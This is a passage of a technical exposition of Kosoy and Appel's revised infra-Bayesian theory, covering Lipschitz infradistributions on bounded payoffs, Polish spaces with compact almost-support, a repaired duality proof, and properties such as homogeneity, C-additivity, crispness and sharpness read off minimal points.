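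Only the proof that H is nonempty gets longer. In the first version, the pair (0, 1) was in H because h never exceeded 1. Now h can exceed 1 (in the example, h(3) = 2), so Kosoy and Appel use the Hahn–Banach theorem to find an affine function that touches h at some payoff and lies on or above it elsewhere. They still state in one line of the proof that h(f) is between 0 and 1 for every f, which is no longer true. This error doesn't affect the proof, because they use the line only to show that h takes finite values, which already follows from the Lipschitz condition.

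### Which old beliefs have a counterpart

The new definition requires h to be Lipschitz, while the old one required only uniform continuity. For a concave, monotone h defined on all of C(X), the two conditions are equivalent. Uniform continuity gives a δ > 0 such that payoffs within δ of each other have values within 1 of each other. If h rose with a slope above 1/δ somewhere along a line, then by concavity it would be at least as steep everywhere further back along that line. It would then change by more than 1 over a step of length δ, which is a contradiction, so 1/δ is a Lipschitz constant for h.

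The square root, h(t) = √t, was an infradistribution on the one-point space under the old definition but has no counterpart under the new one. Suppose that g is a concave function on the real line that equals √t on [0,1]. The slope of g between −1 and 0 must be at least its slope between 0 and t, which is 1/√t. Taking t = 0.0001 gives g(−1) ≤ −100, and the bound decreases without limit as t approaches 0, so g(−1) cannot be finite.

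The new definition also excludes some priors over infinitely many hypotheses. The previous section averaged the functionals min(4ⁱt, 1) with weights 1/2ⁱ, and the average was an infradistribution. At the payoff −1, the i-th functional has the value −4ⁱ and contributes −2ⁱ to the average, so the sum diverges to −∞. The new definition therefore excludes the average, although the divergence doesn't matter to an agent that never faces payoffs below 0.

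One might hope that the larger domain makes the Lipschitz condition automatic, given that a finite, monotone, concave functional on C(X) is always continuous. It does not. Let

h(t) = (1 − e^(−t)) / (1 − e^(−1)).

This function is concave and increasing, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. On [0,1] its slope is at most 1/(1 − e^(−1)), about 1.58, so it satisfies even the strong, bounded form of the old definition. But the slope grows without limit as t goes to −∞. The conjugate is finite for every m ≥ 0, and the infimum of mt + b(m) still equals h(t), so the set and the functional still determine each other. The set, however, contains measures of every mass. For example, the measure with mass 10 needs a b of about 10.02 and is the worst case at t ≈ −1.84. The Lipschitz condition excludes such sets so that compactness arguments still work.

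### Many extensions of one belief

Kosoy and Appel also listed three disadvantages of the new domain. First, isotonic infradistributions behave well only when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This class is closely tied to proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster most, on average, for reporting honest probabilities, but they did not pursue it further. Second, the functional records data that some agents never need. Third, the normalisation becomes harder to justify.

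Adding the pair (3, 0) to the running example shows the extra data. The functional becomes the smallest of 3t, 2t and (t + 1)/2. The new term makes no difference for t ≥ 0, because 3t is at least 2t, but at t = −1 it lowers the value from −2 to −3. In the old theory, the two functionals are the same belief, and (3, 0) is (2, 0) plus the sa-measure (1, 0). In the new theory, they are different infradistributions, and (3, 0) is a minimal point. Adding the pair (0, 1) as well caps the functional at 1, which changes its values only for t > 1. These distinctions don't matter for an agent whose utility lies between 0 and 1.

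Restricting a new functional to C(X,[0,1]) always gives an old infradistribution whose functional is Lipschitz. The corresponding operation on sets is to add all the sa-measures. Extending a functional back to all bounded payoffs requires choosing among many extensions, one of which is the largest.

To construct the extension ĥ, let h be an old functional with Lipschitz constant L, and let g be a payoff whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1. Some affine function φ equals h at g and lies on or above h on C(X,[0,1]). Since g can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving C(X,[0,1]), a slope of the wrong sign or steeper than L would take φ below h. So φ comes from an a-measure of mass at most L. Define ĥ(f) as the infimum of the values at f of all such a-measures, over every choice of g.

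The functional ĥ is concave, monotone and Lipschitz with constant L. It agrees with h at payoffs strictly between 0 and 1, and by continuity on the rest of C(X,[0,1]). Any other concave extension k agrees with h near g, so φ touches k from above at g. If a concave function lies below an affine function near a point where they touch, it lies below that affine function everywhere. So k lies below every φ, and therefore k ≤ ĥ. We call ĥ the maximal extension of h.

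On the one-point space, the maximal extension continues the graph in a straight line at each end. The smaller of 2t and (t + 1)/2 is already maximal because it continues this way, with slope 2 below 0 and slope 1/2 above 1. For a continuum of outcomes, the functional in the previous section integrates 2f(x) − f(x)² over the interval from 0 to 1. This formula can't be used for payoffs above 1, because 2t − t² decreases there. The maximal extension replaces 2t − t² by 2t for negative t and by 1 for t above 1, and integrates the result.

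An agent that does not know which of two beliefs to hold takes the minimum of their functionals, but the minimum of two maximal extensions may not be maximal. Identifying each old belief with its maximal extension therefore does not keep the old theory inside the new one. For example, take h₁(t) = t and let h₂(t) be the smaller of 2t and (t + 1)/2. Each is its own maximal extension. Between 0 and 1, h₁ is never above h₂, so their minimum there is t, and the maximal extension of t is t itself. Outside that interval h₂ is below h₁, so the minimum of the two is less than t and is not maximal.

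| Payoff t | h₁ | h₂ | Minimum | Maximal extension of the minimum on [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In terms of sets, h₁ comes from the pair (1, 0) and h₂ from the pairs (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The old upper completion of (1, 0) already contains the other two pairs, so combining the beliefs adds nothing to it. Raising b can't turn (1, 0) into either of them, so the new set has to keep all three pairs. To work only with maximal extensions, one would have to take the maximal extension again after combining beliefs this way.

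### What the constant 1 no longer stands for

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the conditions h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 fix the values of the worst and best possible payoffs. There is no worst or best payoff once payoffs can be any size. The condition h(0) = 0 still makes sense, but 1 is no longer a special payoff.

Kosoy and Appel mention two alternatives to requiring h(1) = 1. One requires h(−1) = −1, and the other requires the slope of h at 0, in the direction of increasing constants, to be 1. Suppose that for each constant t, h(t) is the smallest of 3t, 2t and (t + 1)/2. This h already satisfies the first rule. Since h(−1) = −3, the second rule would divide h by 3, and since the slope just above 0 is 2, the third would divide it by 2. A guaranteed payoff of 1 would therefore be worth 1, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the rule. The three rules agree whenever h(c) = c for every constant c, as it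 does for plain sets of probabilities and for the relative-entropy functional.

The old rule also fails in more cases than before. Renormalising is impossible when h(0) = h(1), which on C(X,[0,1]) happened only if h was constant. But if h(t) is now the smaller of t and 0, then h(0) and h(1) are both 0 while h(−1) = −1, so the agent can still lose a lot by choosing badly. El Karoui and Ravanelli's price of insurance against losses had the same feature, because gains did not affect it.

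Requiring h(−1) = −1 would handle this example but fail in others. One is the smaller of t + 1 and 0, which is 0 at −1, 0 and 1, and depends on the payoff t only when t is below −1. Kosoy and Appel kept h(1) = 1, which at least ensures that restricting a new infradistribution to payoffs between 0 and 1 gives a normalised old one. They left open whether a better rule exists.

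## Spaces that are not compact

An agent may be unsure about a whole number of any size or a position on the real line. Neither space of outcomes is compact, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence in either. Kosoy and Appel's December 2020 revision also covers Polish spaces, which include both. LF-duality still holds for Polish spaces if infradistributions meet one more condition, but the published proof has a gap where it should have used that condition.

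### Polish spaces

A space is Polish if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point and if, under some suitable metric, every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The fractions are such a countable set on the real line. The natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … form a Polish space if any two different numbers are at distance 1. Every function on this space is continuous, and only its finite subsets are compact. All compact metric spaces are Polish, and so are the open subsets of any Polish space.

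Open subsets matter for updating. Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the agent makes an observation that has probability x if the outcome is x. This rules out only the outcome 0. The remaining outcomes are not a compact space, since 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to the missing point. In the first version, Kosoy and Appel had to put the 0 back. Now they keep it out and measure the distance between x and y as

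|x − y|·min(1/x, 1/y) + |1/x − 1/y|.

Under this metric, the points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … are all more than 1 apart, so the sequence is no longer Cauchy and completeness does not require it to have a limit. The updated belief can also evaluate a payoff such as sin(1/x), which oscillates ever faster as x approaches 0 and cannot be extended continuously to 0.

On a space that isn't compact, continuous payoffs can be unbounded, and Kosoy and Appel admit only the bounded ones, C_B(X). By a theorem of Delbaen, a monotone, concave functional that is finite for every continuous payoff, including the unbounded ones, depends only on the payoffs' values on a single compact set. If all continuous payoffs were admitted, allowing X to be noncompact would therefore add nothing.

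### The extra condition

For any probability distribution on a Polish space and any ε > 0, some compact set contains all but at most ε of the weight. For a set of distributions, there may be no single compact set that works for every member. For example, let δₙ be the distribution on the natural numbers that puts all its weight on n. Every compact set of natural numbers is finite, so it has no weight under δₙ once n is large enough.

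Kosoy and Appel state the extra condition in terms of the functional. A closed set B is a support for h if any two payoffs that agree on B have the same expectation. It is an ε-almost-support if, for any two payoffs f and f′ that agree on B,

|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε·d(f, f′),

where d is the largest difference between the payoffs at any outcome. For example, a standard normal distribution has about 4.6% of its weight outside the interval from −2 to 2, so that interval is a 0.05-almost-support for its expected value. A functional has compact almost-support if it has a compact ε-almost-support for every ε > 0. If X itself is compact, this is automatic, because X is a support.

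An infradistribution functional on a Polish space X (Definition 5 of the revised theory) is still a monotone, concave, Lipschitz function h from C_B(X) to the real numbers with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, but it must also have compact almost-support.

An infradistribution set H (Definition 4) is still a closed, convex, upper-complete and normalised set of a-measures, but a common bound on mass is no longer enough. The measures m that occur in H must form a relatively compact set, meaning that some compact set of measures contains them all. (The published wording places the measures in the space of probability distributions, but Kosoy and Appel must mean all finite measures, since the masses can differ from 1.)

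The two definitions correspond one to one by Theorem 1 of the revised theory. As before, h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in H, and the least b for m is the supremum of h(f) − m(f), now taken over all f in C_B(X).

### Why the two conditions match

By Prokhorov's theorem, a set of non-negative measures on a Polish space is relatively compact exactly when their total masses have a common bound and, for every ε > 0, there is one compact set C such that every measure in the set has mass at most ε outside C. Delbaen notes that the standard textbook covers only probability measures, but that almost the same proof works for bounded sets of non-negative measures. *Semistatic robust utility indifference valuation and robust integral functionals* (2024) gives a version for signed measures.

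The bound on mass corresponds to the Lipschitz condition, by the same crossing argument as for compact X. The other requirement corresponds to compact almost-support. In fact, for any closed set B,

B is an ε-almost-support for h exactly when m(X∖B) ≤ ε for every measure m in H.

Suppose first that every m in H has at most ε of its mass outside B. If f and f′ agree on B, then m(f) and m(f′) differ by at most ε·d(f, f′) for every m. Adding b to both and taking the infimum over H preserves this bound, so B is an ε-almost-support.

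Now suppose that B is an ε-almost-support and (m, b) is in H. Take a continuous function g with values between 0 and 1 that is 0 on B. For any c > 0, the payoffs −cg and 0 agree on B, so h(−cg) ≥ −εc. Since (m, b) is in H,

b − c·m(g) ≥ h(−cg) ≥ −εc,

which gives m(g) ≤ ε + b/c. Letting c grow shows that m(g) ≤ ε. Finally, let g(x) be n times the distance from x to B, capped at 1. As n increases, this function rises to 1 everywhere outside B, so m(X∖B) ≤ ε.

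Kosoy and Appel proved the match for compact sets, using directional derivatives of h. They expected almost-supports to have this description in terms of measures, but said they had not proved it. The argument above also gives a short proof of their result that every infradistribution has a smallest support. With ε = 0, a closed set is a support exactly when no measure in H has mass outside it, so the smallest support is the closure of the union of the supports of the measures in H. Kosoy and Appel instead proved this result by intersecting supports two at a time, then countably many, then arbitrarily many.

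### Three beliefs about a natural number

Suppose an agent knows only that a random natural number has a mean of at most 5. The matching set pairs every such distribution with every b ≥ 0. By Markov's inequality, each of these distributions gives the numbers from N upwards a total probability of at most 5/N. The numbers from 0 to 499 are therefore a 0.01-almost-support, and the belief has compact almost-support. The bound is exact, because the distribution with probability 0.01 on 500 and 0.99 on 0 has mean 5. A payoff of −1 from 500 upwards and 0 below therefore has the value −0.01.

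If the agent knows that the mean is exactly 5, the functional is the same as if it knew only that the mean is at most 5. Putting probability 5/n on n and the rest on 0 gives a mean of 5 for every n ≥ 5, but these distributions converge weakly to δ₀, whose mean is 0. The set is therefore not closed, and its closure adds all the distributions with smaller means. The total probability is still 1 in the limit.

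An agent that knows nothing at all about the number would use

h(f) = the infimum of f(n) over all n.

This functional is monotone, concave and normalised, with Lipschitz constant 1. For any finite set C, the payoff that is 0 on C and −1 elsewhere agrees with the zero payoff on C, but the functional gives it the value −1 instead of 0. C is therefore an ε-almost-support only if ε is at least 1, so the revised theory excludes complete ignorance about a natural number. In the set form, this belief contains every δₙ, and the sequence (δₙ) has no convergent subsequence.

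The third belief is the relative-entropy functional h(f) = −ln P(e^(−f)), where P gives each number n the probability 1/2^(n+1). Let C be the numbers from 0 to 9, so the numbers outside C have total probability 1/1024. Let the payoff f be 0 on C and −c elsewhere. Then h(f) = −ln(1 + (e^c − 1)/1024).

| Loss c outside C | Value h | Change in h per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0017 | 0.0017 |
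| 10 | −3.11 | 0.31 |
| 100 | −93.07 | 0.93 |

The last column approaches 1 as c grows, and the same happens for a larger finite set, but at larger values of c. So the functional does not have compact almost-support, and the same is true for any P that gives infinitely many numbers a positive probability. The least b for a distribution is its relative entropy to P, so the set contains δₙ with b = (n + 1)·ln 2. As n grows, these measures escape to infinity and the penalty b increases.

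### Linear functionals that are not measures

Kosoy and Appel apply the Fenchel–Moreau theorem on C_B(X) to show that going from a functional to its set and back gives the same functional. The theorem's conjugate is defined on the dual of C_B(X), which they take to be the space of finite signed measures. That is correct only if X is compact, which is the case the Riesz representation theorem covers.

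Alexandrov's theorem describes the true dual of C_B(X). *Vector Measures on Topological Spaces* (Khurana, 2007) states that every continuous linear functional on C_B(X) is the integral against a bounded, finitely additive measure that satisfies a regularity condition. These measures need only be defined on the algebra of sets generated by the zero-sets of bounded continuous functions. *Monetary Utility Functions on $C_b(X)$ Spaces* (Delbaen, 2022) describes the same dual through countably additive measures on the Stone–Čech compactification of X, a compact space that contains X. Some of those measures put mass on the points added to X, and Delbaen calls this the difficulty in proving a representation theorem for worst-case functionals.

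A Banach limit on the natural numbers is an example of a functional that does not come from a countably additive measure. It is a monotone linear functional L on bounded sequences that assigns every convergent sequence its limit. Such functionals exist by the Hahn–Banach theorem. A payoff of 1 on a single number n and 0 elsewhere converges to 0, so L assigns it the value 0. If L came from a countably additive measure, every single number would therefore have measure 0, and the total mass would be 0 instead of L(1) = 1.

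A Banach limit L is concave, monotone, normalised and Lipschitz, so it meets every condition of Definition 5 except compact almost-support. Its set is empty, because any member (m, b) would have to satisfy m(cf) + b ≥ L(cf) for every payoff f and every number c, positive or negative. This would force m(f) = L(f) for every f, and no measure m satisfies that. The infimum over an empty set is +∞, so converting L to its set and back does not recover L. The published proof that H is nonempty fails because it assumes that the slope of a hyperplane touching the graph of h is a measure.

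Cheridito and colleagues construct a similar functional from an increasing sequence that never reaches its supremum. Some finitely additive probability gives the sequence an expected value equal to the supremum. This probability must be 0 on every set {1, …, n}, since a positive probability there would make the expected value less than the supremum.

The other round trip has no such gap. Its proof separates a pair from H using a linear functional on measures that is continuous under weak convergence, and every such functional comes from a payoff in C_B(X).

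### Closing the gap

The compact almost-support condition rules out Banach limits. A payoff that is 0 on a finite set and 1 elsewhere has Banach limit 1, so no finite set is an ε-almost-support for ε below 1. The condition also implies that every slope used in the proof is a measure.

Fix a payoff f. Since h is concave and Lipschitz, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a continuous linear functional ψ such that

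h(f + g) ≤ h(f) + ψ(g) for every g in C_B(X).

If g ≥ 0, then h(f + g) ≥ h(f), so ψ(g) ≥ 0. Let C be a compact ε-almost-support, and let g be a non-negative payoff that is 0 on C and at most K elsewhere. Putting −g into the inequality gives

ψ(g) ≤ h(f) − h(f − g) ≤ εK.

Now take payoffs g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ … that decrease to 0 at every outcome, with g₁ at most K. On the compact set C they converge uniformly, by Dini's theorem, so for any δ > 0 they are eventually at most δ there. Split such a gₙ into the part up to δ and the excess over δ. The excess is 0 on C, so

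ψ(gₙ) ≤ δ·ψ(1) + εK.

Both δ and ε can be as small as we like, so ψ(gₙ) approaches 0. By the Daniell–Stone theorem, a monotone linear functional with this property is the integral against a countably additive measure m.

Let b = h(f) − m(f). The first inequality then becomes m(f′) + b ≥ h(f′) for every payoff f′, and setting f′ = 0 gives b ≥ 0. So (m, b) is in H, and its value for f is h(f). Therefore H is nonempty, its functional is h, and for every payoff some pair in H attains the infimum, so the revised Theorem 1 is true.

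This argument follows a 2015 proof by Cheridito and colleagues, which uses Hahn–Banach and then Daniell–Stone in the same way. Their proof is for convex functionals with a continuity property that follows from compact almost-support.

Another option is to keep the published argument and change the topology on C_B(X), which determines which linear functionals are continuous. Sentilles (1972), in *Bounded continuous functions on a completely regular space*, introduced three topologies for this purpose. Under one of them, the dual consists of the tight measures, whose mass outside a compact set can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough set. Every finite measure on a Polish space is tight, so the dual consists of all finite signed measures, as Kosoy and Appel wanted.

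To use this topology, one has to show that h is continuous in it. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L, and f and f′ differ by at most δ on a compact ε-almost-support. Then

|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ Lδ + ε·d(f, f′).

To see this, we can clip f′ so that it stays within δ of f everywhere. The clipped payoff still agrees with f′ on the almost-support. Kosoy and Appel construct a payoff like this with Michael's selection theorem, but clipping is enough. *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on $C_b$* (Nendel, 2022) proves that a bound of this form makes a monotone convex functional continuous in the topology, and changing signs gives the result for h. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem then applies with measures as the dual.

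### What the duality needs

Compact almost-support is stricter than the duality requires. Delbaen and Nendel found the exact condition under which countably additive measures represent a functional. For a worst-case expectation h, the condition is that h(fₙ) approaches h(f) whenever the payoffs fₙ decrease to f at every outcome. Nendel reports that the problem of finding this condition had been open for almost a decade.

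A second condition requires the same for payoffs that increase to f. For a monotone concave functional it implies the first, and Delbaen proves that it holds exactly when, for every k, the measures whose least b is at most k form a compact set. It also guarantees that some measure attains the worst case for every payoff. The functionals on the natural numbers show that all these conditions differ:

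| Functional | Decreasing payoffs | Increasing payoffs | Compact almost-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative entropy to P | Yes | Yes | No |
| Infimum over all numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Banach limit | No | No | No |

The infimum fails the second condition. The payoff that is −1 from n upwards and 0 below n increases pointwise to 0 as n grows, while its infimum stays at −1. The payoff 1/(n + 1) has infimum 0, but its expected value is positive under every probability distribution.

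The relative-entropy functional passes because distant measures carry large penalties. Nendel gives an equivalent form of the second condition in which the compact set may depend on the size of the payoffs, whereas compact almost-support requires one set for payoffs of every size. If two payoffs between −1 and 1 agree on the first 10 numbers, their relative-entropy values differ by less than 0.01. For payoffs between −10 and 10, agreement on the first 36 numbers is enough for the same bound.

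Kosoy and Appel could therefore have kept a one-to-one correspondence under the first condition alone. The sets would need only a common bound on mass, and normalisation would have to use infima that might not be attained by any pair. This would again allow complete ignorance and the relative-entropy functional. But many of their other proofs rely on compactness, so they chose the stricter condition.

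### Payoffs that jump

Kosoy and Appel also considered allowing all bounded measurable payoffs, including discontinuous ones. An agent could then update on any measurable event, whereas with continuous payoffs it can update only on events whose indicator function is continuous, or on likelihoods that vary continuously. They did not pursue this version because its set form would need finitely additive measures and they expected technical trouble throughout.

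Cheridito and colleagues prove the representation by finitely additive measures that such a version would use. Restricting it to countably additive measures would require more than the continuity condition that suffices for continuous payoffs. Nendel cites a risk measure on bounded measurable functions that meets this condition but has no countably additive measure below it. On the natural numbers, every function is continuous, so the two versions have the same payoffs, and compact almost-support already excludes measures that are only finitely additive.

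## A finer dictionary: reading properties off the minimal points

In the revised theory, normalisation puts only loose limits on the minimal points (λμ, b) of an infradistribution: b is at least 0, λ + b is at least 1, and some minimal point attains each bound. Kosoy and Appel matched several stricter conditions on λ and b with equations for h:

| Property | Condition on h, for every a ≥ 0 and every constant c | Every minimal point has | If μ is true, the expected payoff is at least |
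|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f) | b = 0 | h(f)/λ |
| Lipschitz constant at most 1 | h changes by no more than the largest change in the payoff | λ ≤ 1 | (h(f) − b)/λ |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) | λ + b = 1 | 1 − (1 − h(f))/λ |
| C-additive | h(c) = c, or equivalently h(f + c) = h(f) + c | λ = 1 | h(f) − b |
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(f) |
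| Sharp | h(f) = the minimum of f over a compact set C | λ = 1 and b = 0, and μ ranges over all distributions on C | h(f) |

The last column follows from the definition of the set. Every pair (λμ, b) in it satisfies λμ(f) + b ≥ h(f), so μ(f) is at least (h(f) − b)/λ when λ is positive. Under a crisp belief, the agent can therefore expect at least h(f) if the true distribution is in the set. Under the other beliefs, the guarantee depends on which distribution is true.

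### Homogeneous beliefs

A homogeneous belief is a set of measures with no guaranteed utility, though the measures may differ in mass. For example, let one measure put weight 1 on heads and another put weight 3 on tails, so that

h(f) = the smaller of f(H) and 3·f(T).

Updating can produce masses above 1. Suppose one hypothesis gives an observation probability 0.3 and then predicts heads, while another gives it probability 0.9 and then predicts tails. If the agent assigns payoff 0 to everything the observation rules out, the updated measures have masses 0.3 and 0.9. Renormalisation divides both by 0.3, which gives 1 and 3. The masses therefore show how strongly the observation favours each hypothesis.

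They also affect decisions. An agent with 50 cents that can bet at even odds does best by betting 25 cents on heads. It then has 75 cents after heads and 25 cents after tails, and both measures give the value 0.75. If both masses were 1, it would do best not to bet.

### Proof that homogeneity removes b

If every minimal point has b = 0, multiplying a payoff by a multiplies its value at every minimal point by a, and so multiplies the infimum by a. The converse follows from the scaling argument for plain sets of probabilities, but Kosoy and Appel prove it by separating two convex sets.

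Suppose h is homogeneous but some minimal point (m, b) has b > 0. Its affine function φ(f) = m(f) + b lies on or above h. We define two convex sets. The first is the region on or below the graph of h. The second, A, consists of the points (sf, sy) with y > φ(f) and 0 < s ≤ 1, which are the points strictly above the graph of φ scaled towards the origin by s.

The two sets have no point in common. If (sf, sy) were on or below the graph of h, then

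sy ≤ h(sf) = s·h(f) ≤ s·φ(f) < sy,

which is impossible. The equality is the only step that uses homogeneity.

Kosoy and Appel leave the convexity of A to the reader, calling the check tedious, and then use the Hahn–Banach theorem to find a hyperplane between the two sets. Describing A directly does both more quickly. A point (g, z) is in A exactly when z > m(g) + s·b for some allowed s. Since s can be as small as we like, this means z > m(g). So A is the open half-space above the graph of the linear function ψ(g) = m(g), which is convex, and that graph is the separating hyperplane.

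The region on or below h does not meet A, so ψ lies on or above h. Since ψ is also lower than φ by b everywhere, the pair (m, 0) is in the set, so (m, b) is not minimal.

The running example h(t) = min(2t, (t + 1)/2) is not homogeneous, and the shrinking fails for it. Its minimal point (0.5, 0.5) corresponds to the affine function 0.5t + 0.5. Shrinking its constant term by s = ½ gives 0.5t + 0.25, which at t = 1/3 is about 0.42, below h's value of about 0.67.

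### Mass at most 1

The Lipschitz constant of h is the least upper bound on the masses λ of the minimal points, so it is at most 1 exactly when every minimal point has λ ≤ 1. One can then read λ as the probability that the draw from μ takes place. El Karoui and Ravanelli assign the probability 1 − λ to default and apply their risk measures to claims that pay nothing if default occurs.

In an infradistribution, normalisation requires b ≥ 1 − λ, where 1 − λ is the probability that the draw does not take place. The agent therefore receives at least 1 on average when there is no draw. In a cohomogeneous belief, the agent receives exactly 1. Kosoy and Appel describe this case as an experiment that may never start, with a reward of 1 if it doesn't.

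The coin belief with a guaranteed part, from the first section, is cohomogeneous. Its functional is

h(f) = the smaller of 0.4·f(H) + 0.6·f(T) and 0.5·f(H) + 0.5.

Doubling a payoff's shortfall from 1 doubles the worst-case expected shortfall. For example, a payoff of 0.5 on heads and 1 on tails has value 0.75, which is 0.25 short of 1. If the payoff on heads falls to 0, the value is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of 1.

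A change of variable reduces the proof for cohomogeneity to the one for homogeneity. Let k(g) = h(1 + g) − 1. The equation for cohomogeneity becomes k(ag) = a·k(g). A pair (λμ, b) gives 1 + g the value λμ(g) + λ + b. Subtracting 1 gives the pair's value for k, which has constant term λ + b − 1. By the previous proof, this term is 0 at every minimal point.

### C-additive beliefs

C-additivity means that h(c) = c for every constant payoff c. As in the older theorems, this forces λ = 1 at every minimal point, because the point's value λc + b must be at least c for every constant c, and unless λ = 1 this fails for some large positive or negative c. Conversely, if every λ is 1, adding c to a payoff adds c to its value at every minimal point, so h(f + c) = h(f) + c.

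Each minimal point of a C-additive belief is a probability distribution with a penalty b. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe such distributions as models "taken more or less seriously". They also interpret the penalty in terms of acceptable payoffs, which are those whose worst-case value h(f) is at least 0. The least b for a distribution Q is the supremum of the expected losses of acceptable payoffs under Q.

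The relative-entropy functional of a fair coin gives a penalty of ln 2 to the distribution where tails is certain, so a loss of more than ln 2 on tails is unacceptable however large the prize on heads.

Föllmer and Weber treat this functional as one member of a family with a parameter γ > 0:

h(f) = −(1/γ)·ln P(e^(−γf)), with penalty R(Q‖P)/γ.

For a ticket that pays 1 on heads, the value is about 0.49 when γ = 0.1, 0.38 when γ = 1 and 0.07 when γ = 10. As γ approaches 0, the penalties on all distributions except P grow without limit, and h approaches the ordinary expected value. As γ grows, the penalties disappear, and h approaches the lowest payoff among outcomes with positive probability under P. So the family runs from a single distribution to a sharp belief, and every member in between is C-additive but not crisp, unless P puts all its probability on one outcome.

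### The same equation for payoffs between 0 and 1

The slope argument used arbitrarily large constants. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, h(c) = c is a much weaker condition, and the coin belief with a guaranteed part satisfies it even though the second of its two a-measures has mass 0.5. For a constant c, the two a-measures give the values c and 0.5c + 0.5. The first is the minimum whenever c is at most 1, so h(c) = c.

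The other form of C-additivity, h(f + c) = h(f) + c, fails for this belief even within the smaller range. A ticket that pays 0.5 on tails has the value 0.3. Adding 0.5 to both payoffs raises the value only to 0.75, not the 0.8 that C-additivity would give, so the two forms are no longer equivalent. When the theory allows all bounded payoffs, the effect of the lighter a-measure can already be seen at the constant 3, because h(3) is 2.

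For a bounded infradistribution on payoffs between 0 and 1, h(c) = c holds for every constant c exactly when at least one minimal point is a probability distribution with b = 0. A minimal point with total mass λ and constant term b gives c the value λc + b. The difference λc + b − c is linear in c and, by normalisation, non-negative at 0 and 1. If h(c) = c for some c strictly between 0 and 1, the difference is 0 there for a minimal point that attains h(c). It must then be 0 everywhere, so λ = 1 and b = 0. Conversely, such a point gives h(c) ≤ c, while concavity and normalisation give h(c) ≥ c. The condition therefore constrains only one minimal point here, but it constrains every minimal point when h is defined on all bounded payoffs.

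### Crisp beliefs

For mathematical simplicity, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* works only with crisp beliefs, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions.

Any two of homogeneity, cohomogeneity and C-additivity imply crispness, because any two of the equations b = 0, λ + b = 1 and λ = 1 imply the third. Homogeneity and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 also imply crispness, because together they give b = 0 and λ ≤ 1 at every minimal point. Normalisation gives λ + b ≥ 1, so λ = 1.

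The functional form gives another proof. Since h(0) = 0, the Lipschitz condition gives h(−1) ≥ −1. By concavity, h(0) is at least the average of h(1) and h(−1), so h(−1) ≤ −1. Therefore h(−1) = −1 and, by homogeneity, h(c) = c for every constant c.

Both proofs need h(1) = 1. El Karoui and Ravanelli's price of insurance against losses, with its sign changed, is homogeneous with Lipschitz constant at most 1, but it has h(1) = 0. Its measures have total masses from 0 to the discount factor, so it is not crisp.

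Average Value at Risk, a standard risk measure that Föllmer and Weber also discuss, gives a crisp belief after a change of sign. Fix a distribution P and a level a between 0 and 1. The belief's set contains every distribution Q that gives no event more than 1/a times its probability under P, and h(f) is the average payoff over the worst fraction a of cases. For a fair die that pays its face value, with a = 1/3, Q can put at most ½ on any face. The worst case puts ½ on 1 and ½ on 2, so h(f) is 1.5. Unlike the relative-entropy functional, this belief has compact almost-support on the natural numbers, because every Q gives the complement of a finite set at most 1/a times the probability that P gives it.

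The simplest crisp beliefs have a single minimal point. Normalisation then gives b = 0 and λ = 1, so the belief is an ordinary probability distribution. Aryal and colleagues use such beliefs to check their reinforcement-learning agent. If every hypothesis has one minimal point and the agent averages its hypotheses with prior weights, its updates reduce to Bayes' rule.

### Sharp beliefs

In a sharp belief, the agent knows only that the outcome is in a compact set C. The worst case is the outcome in C with the lowest payoff. No distribution on C has a lower expected payoff than that, and the distribution that puts all its weight on that outcome attains it. C need not be convex, because it is a set of outcomes, not of distributions. Because C must be compact, a sharp belief cannot express complete ignorance about a natural number.

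For a coin, there are only three sharp beliefs: heads is certain, tails is certain, or either could happen. The belief that p lies between 0.4 and 0.7 is crisp but not sharp. Still, it is a weighted average of those three beliefs:

h(f) = 0.4·f(H) + 0.3·f(T) + 0.3·(the smaller of f(H) and f(T)).

Kosoy and Appel prove that no sharp belief is an average of different crisp beliefs. Suppose two crisp beliefs average to the sharp belief on C. Neither can contain a distribution with weight outside C, since that weight would remain in the average. Both must contain every distribution that puts all its weight on one point of C, because such a distribution is not a mixture of others. Both sets are closed and convex, so they contain every distribution on C and are therefore equal.

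Kosoy and Appel expected that some other crisp beliefs also cannot be averages, and an example with three outcomes confirms this. Let

h(f) = the smaller of f(1) and (f(2) + f(3))/2.

The set is the line segment from certainty of outcome 1 to an even chance of outcomes 2 and 3. Any two crisp beliefs that average to it must be segments in the same direction, starting from the same certainty. Neither can be longer than the original, because it would need negative probabilities. Their lengths average to the original length, so neither can be shorter, and both equal the original segment. The belief is not sharp, since it excludes certainty of outcome 2 but contains other points that give outcome 2 positive probability.

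### Five beliefs compared

The minimal points are enough to classify the main examples. The last column gives the strongest property that each belief has.

| Belief | λ | b | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with p between 0.4 and 0.7 | 1 | 0 | Crisp |
| Smaller of f(H) and 3·f(T) | 1 to 3 | 0 | Homogeneous |
| Coin with a guaranteed part | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − λ | Cohomogeneous |
| Relative entropy to a fair coin | 1 | 0 to ln 2 | C-additive |
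| min(2t, (t + 1)/2) | 0.5 to 2 | (2 − λ)/3 | None |

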